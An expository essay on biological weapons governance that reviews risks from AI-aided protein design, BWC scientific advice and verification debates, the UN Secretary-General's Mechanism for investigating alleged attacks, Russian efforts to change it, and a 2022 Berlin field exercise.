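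In November 2024 the committee judged that the benefits of AI for research still clearly exceeded the risks of misuse. However, it expected the risks to grow, mainly because knowledge would become easier to access and new agents could emerge that defenders could not identify or protect against. It mentioned several possible safeguards, including a voluntary pledge by researchers in the United States to use protein design only for peaceful purposes, and discussions about using AI to screen orders placed with DNA suppliers and cloud labs. Screening orders has an advantage over reviewing research projects because a supplier can check a suspicious sequence whether it came from a university's model or a company's.

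The speed of change also makes local review harder. TAB's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, a summary of the 2026 study for the Bundestag, calls continuous monitoring essential for this reason. The guiding questions allow a KEF to review a project again later, but the KEF would have to know that the model had become more capable. Leopoldina reports that the Joint Committee's mandate now runs until 2030, which gives it time to develop advice for such cases. The committee could help KEFs review academic models more often, but monitoring company models would require the companies' cooperation or a public authority with the legal power to inspect them.

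## Scientific advice, verification and investigation under the treaties

A national review committee can advise on an experiment, but it cannot tell one government whether another is complying with the BWC. The shift from binding checks to national preparedness that Jakob described in 2021 did not resolve that question.

In *Die Covid-19-Pandemie*, Jakob (2020) describes how BWC members turned to national legislation, terrorism prevention and preparedness, while the non-aligned states won more attention for development and the peaceful use of biotechnology. She sees value in this because a good health system limits the harm from any outbreak and may deter an attack. But preparedness gives a government no evidence about its rivals, and she warns that misreading their defensive research could set off a biological arms race. She would leave pandemic preparedness to the WHO and have the BWC concentrate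 on disarmament. A separate international forum could handle matters that concern both, such as DURC and outbreaks of unclear origin.

### Scientific advice

The BWC's ban automatically covers new agents, but its members still need to know what has become possible. CWC members can draw on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, whose independent experts advise the organisation's Director-General. In 2025 a temporary working group under the board was studying AI. Such advice may not lead to prompt action, however. The advisers reported on Novichok agents long before the CWC's schedules were extended.

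The BWC has no such board. Each government relies on its own experts to follow scientific developments, so a country with a large biotechnology sector will notice far more than one with a handful of specialists. Members made the review of science and technology a standing item at their meetings from 2012 to 2015, as the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2013) recorded. Switzerland proposed a more permanent arrangement in *Establishing a dedicated structure for the review of developments* (2013).

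The main design question is who would sit on a BWC advisory body. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the BWC* (Revill, 2023) compares limited, open-ended and hybrid models. A small panel could work quickly and develop expertise, but governments without a seat might distrust its conclusions. An open-ended body would let every member state send experts, but it would probably be slower, and wealthy countries could still dominate because they have more experts to send. In a hybrid, a small group could prepare assessments for a larger meeting to discuss.

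Members would also have to decide who chooses the topics and who approves the findings. If governments choose the topics, they can keep awkward ones off the agenda, but if scientists choose freely, they may produce reports that no diplomat uses. Approval matters even more, because one government can suppress a finding if every state has to approve it. Letting the experts publish in their own name would avoid this, and states could then debate the policy consequences separately. The International Science Council (2025) called for a dedicated body to assess new science systematically and advise continuously, with defined functions such as monitoring and horizon scanning (looking for early signs of important developments).

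Jakob has followed these negotiations for years, and her expectations have varied. In *Balanced Minimalism*, Becker-Jakob (2013) concluded that the BWC's framework addressed relevant issues but left little room for immediate improvement. She recommended some short-term actions and a strategic dialogue, partly to preserve the BWC's character as the only multilateral forum for biological disarmament.

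Ten years later, in *B-Waffen-Übereinkommen* (2023), Jakob was somewhat more hopeful. She called the treaty's Ninth Review Conference, held in late 2022, a moderate success given the war in Ukraine and the general crisis of arms control. Members could not agree on a joint review of the treaty, partly because of a dispute over Russia's accusations that Ukraine and the United States were conducting illegal biological weapons activities. But they did give the secretariat an extra post and set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification, which they had not officially discussed since 2001. The group was to develop two mechanisms, one for scientific and technological developments and one for cooperation on peaceful uses of biology, ideally before the end of 2025.

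Jakob saw a broad willingness across regions to abandon dogmatic positions, and thought progress was more attainable than it had been for many years. She also warned that individual states could block it, because BWC members decide by consensus. Events in 2025 supported both observations. According to SIPRI, the BWC working group moved from conceptual debate to concrete drafting that year, and its chairperson submitted the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for the session of 8–12 December. Procedural deadlock then prevented the group from formally adopting a substantive report. That year's meeting of all the member states also failed to reach consensus on substantive matters.

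The deadlock left the BWC without the scientific mechanism that the working group was supposed to deliver. It strengthens the case for letting an advisory body publish without unanimous approval, although states would still need consensus to create such a body.

### Verification

Scientific advisers can explain what a new technique makes possible, but they cannot tell whether a particular government is misusing it. In 2005, Jakob, Müller and Wunderlich proposed an interim mechanism for suspected breaches. In 2020, Jakob suggested voluntary or politically binding transparency measures as another interim solution, because she considered new legally binding ones unlikely in the near future.

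In the long term, Jakob wants a verification system that combines the declarations and inspections planned in the 1990s with measures aimed at scientists and laboratories. These would include codes of conduct, security conditions on research funding, and binding global standards for handling dangerous pathogens. The system would combine both because biotechnology has grown to involve many companies and institutions that a purely state-centred system would miss. She accepts that it could not provide certainty, but it would show what normal activity looks like, making irregularities easier to detect and false accusations easier to refute.

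The BWC's existing transparency measures could supply some of this information. Members' annual reports cover topics such as biodefence research and vaccine production. Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024), in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*, found that 111 members, or 59 per cent, filed one in 2024, the highest share ever. However, members do not collectively check the reports for accuracy or follow up inconsistencies. Some countries also invite foreign experts to visit their laboratories. Georgia used such a visit to answer Russian accusations about one of its facilities, and Jakob judged that the visit had convinced the observers. China, Russia and many non-aligned states reject these voluntary reviews, and China has called for a return to the earlier negotiations.

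UNIDIR (2024), the UN's disarmament research institute, reported that many states still seemed to be in the "early stages of conceptual thinking" about BWC verification and differed even over what it should achieve. Any system will look like a failure if its aim is to catch every secret laboratory, but it could be worth having if the aim is to make cheating harder and riskier. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* says that states are also split over method. Some want a legally binding verification treaty, while pragmatists would use the working group to find whatever measures might strengthen the BWC. The article also notes that a working paper by the United States and six other members was more concrete than any proposal in over two decades.

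Verification would be easier if states agreed on what counts as suspicious. The objective criteria that CNTR (2024) recommends could give them grounds for asking questions. A laboratory that held more than an agreed amount of an agent would have to explain why, but a smaller amount would still be illegal if someone intended it as a weapon. Somebody would still need the authority to judge the explanation. According to CNTR (2024), the UN Security Council tried to take on more of this authority in 2004 through a resolution on the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but had only limited success.

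According to SIPRI, in 2025 the United States used the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to encourage other countries to join a US-led initiative on AI verification, meant to improve monitoring and enforcement of the BWC. AI could plausibly help with the work Jakob has in mind, because software can compare more declarations, trade records and scientific publications than a small secretariat could read, and pick out departures from a country's usual pattern.

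Jakob and colleagues give two past examples of what such a search might find. UN inspectors noticed Iraq's rising imports of material for growing bacteria and eventually uncovered its biological weapons programme. An online order for a large quantity of castor beans, from which ricin can be made, helped alert the German authorities to the Cologne plot. The three authors think AI tools may help investigators gather and organise such data. But they stress that the indicators prove nothing by themselves and that people must still evaluate the results and put them in political context.

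They are also wary of "black box" automated laboratory tests, because outsiders cannot easily see how the tests reached a result. The same objection applies to AI verification. A government accused on the basis of a model's output could dismiss the model as biased, especially if a rival had built it. More data would not settle the dispute either, since many of the purchases and experiments needed for a weapon also have peaceful uses. The authors wrote about investigations in 2024, before the American appeal, so their cautious support for AI tools is not an endorsement of the US initiative.

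### How the UN investigates an alleged attack

The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM) allows investigations of alleged biological weapons use, even though the BWC has no inspectors. It covers only alleged use, so investigators cannot use it to search for a secret stockpile. The General Assembly established it in 1987, after experts confirmed Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran, and the Security Council recognised it in 1988. Since the OPCW now handles most chemical cases, efforts to strengthen the UNSGM focus on biological ones.

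Jakob and colleagues explain the procedure:

1. Any UN member state can request an investigation, provided it presents evidence that an attack may have occurred. It can accuse another state or ask for help in clearing its own name.
2. The Secretary-General evaluates the evidence, if necessary with expert consultants, and should announce a decision within 24 hours. Only a few reasons justify a refusal, such as insufficient evidence or danger to the team.
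3. The Secretary-General chooses a team from a roster of experts nominated by governments, alerts three laboratories and negotiates access with the host country. The team should leave within 48 hours of the decision.
4. On site, the team takes samples, interviews patients, witnesses and officials, and considers plausible explanations for what happened. It must document who has handled each piece of evidence.
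5. Two laboratories analyse the samples. If they disagree, the team can consult the third.
6. The team reports to the Secretary-General, and all UN members receive the results. Whether the team also tries to identify the attacker depends on its mandate.

The Security Council has no formal role, so its permanent members cannot veto an investigation. In the 1980s, Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent experts to Iran even though the United States and the Soviet Union initially opposed it. But a host government can still keep investigators out. When the United States accused Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union of chemical attacks in the early 1980s, the accused governments refused to cooperate and the UN experts reached no firm conclusion. Independent experts later found that the "yellow rain" incidents, which the United States had also attributed to toxins, probably had a natural cause.

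The official deadlines are also optimistic. In 2013, five months passed between Syria's request and the dispatch of a team, which confirmed chemical weapons use in four of the seven cases it investigated. No Secretary-General has yet used the UNSGM for a suspected attack with a living pathogen.

A biological attack would be harder to prove than a chemical one, because bacteria and viruses occur naturally, while a nerve agent at the scene is strong evidence of an attack. Signs of genetic engineering would not be proof either, since a modified virus might have escaped from a legitimate laboratory. Investigators also look for outbreaks in the wrong season, unusual patterns of illness, or genetically similar first cases in widely separated places. These clues are especially important if the agent is newly designed, because it might have no close match in the reference collection of pathogen genomes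 that laboratories supporting the UNSGM are building.

Jakob and her co-authors therefore want governments to nominate more specialists in bioinformatics and molecular forensics, who can recognise engineered pathogens. They think that only some states could use the most advanced techniques to develop weapons, and that terrorists would more likely use existing pathogens. The cases that are hardest to investigate scientifically may also be the most difficult politically, because the suspect would be a technically capable government that could contest the findings.

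### Protecting and extending the mechanism

Russia has tried to change the UNSGM since 2020. Its first draft resolution called for a review of the guidelines and would have confined allegations of biological weapons use to the BWC's procedures, under which complaints go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The General Assembly's disarmament committee rejected the draft by 67 votes to 31, with 63 abstentions. Iran supported the resolution as a whole but opposed the paragraph on the Council, which it considers dominated by the West. Russia dropped that paragraph from its 2021 and 2022 drafts and lost both votes. However, it also proposed separate procedures under the BWC for investigations through the Council.

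Russia argues that the UNSGM's guidelines from the 1980s need updating because technology has changed. The point is reasonable on its face, and Jakob and colleagues agree that the mechanism must adapt, but they want it to do so through new expertise and training. The guidelines are general enough to fit different cases, and experts already updated the technical appendices in 2007. Reopening the guidelines would give hostile governments a chance to weaken the mechanism's independence, which Jakob and colleagues consider one of its greatest strengths.

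They recommend that governments provide steady funding, nominate experts from underrepresented regions and resist attempts to weaken the mechanism. In November 2024 the roster contained 92 laboratories, including 47 in the group of Western European and other states and only one in Latin America and the Caribbean. A narrow selection makes findings easier to dismiss as Western. The authors ask UNODA, which manages the roster, to continue broadening it and to plan for cases in which health officials or police are investigating the same outbreak. They also want researchers to study how new technology affects the UNSGM.

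Jakob has also supported a wider role for international investigators. In 2020 she proposed a mechanism to examine unusual outbreaks without first assuming an attack. This could be done by extending the UNSGM's mandate or by creating a new body modelled on the UNSGM. The need for such a mechanism was clear during COVID-19, when there was too little evidence of an attack to justify a UNSGM mission and the WHO had no mandate beyond epidemiology. NTI has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism for such cases. The 2024 PRIF report recognises the gap NTI wants to fill, but says the plan's political, financial and technical feasibility may need further discussion.

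### A rehearsal in Berlin

Germany hosted the best available test of the UNSGM's readiness to investigate a biological attack. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues, 2025), which Jakob co-wrote, describes the exercise. A virtual planning exercise took place in September 2020, and a ten-day field exercise followed in Berlin two years later. UNODA selected 19 experts from 16 countries for the team.

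In the scenario, drug-resistant plague had spread among refugees in a fictional country, whose government suspected a hostile neighbour and asked the UN to investigate. The team had to cross difficult borders, negotiate with officials, collect samples, interview people through interpreters and cope with the press. Ten observers, coordinated by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, evaluated the team's work.

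The paper concludes that the UNSGM is operationally ready and that the training programme has succeeded, since the experts understood the mechanism and the investigative process. It also identifies weaknesses in mission planning, familiarity with equipment, deciding which samples to take first and interviewing. Some experts were unsure what support the UN's internal task force could offer. Organisers have since developed courses on sampling, shipping infectious material and investigative interviews, and a package to help experts prepare for deployment.

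These results are encouraging, but all ten authors disclose that they belonged to the teams that organised or evaluated the exercise. Conditions were also favourable in important ways, because the host government had requested the investigation, the disease was familiar, and UNODA had chosen people who had already taken its basic course. Jakob and colleagues acknowledge that training all of the more than 600 experts on the roster is still a distant goal. The exercise therefore shows that a prepared team can carry out the procedure, but it is weaker evidence of how a sudden mission to an uncooperative country with an unknown pathogen would go.

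The Stimson Center's *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations*, which followed a workshop in December 2025, advises planners to assume that any future team will work in a "non-permissive" environment, where it cannot take access, security or reliable information for granted. A future exercise could test a team in these conditions by giving the host government something to hide. Brackmann and colleagues suggest holding large exercises more often, since the first two were eight years apart.
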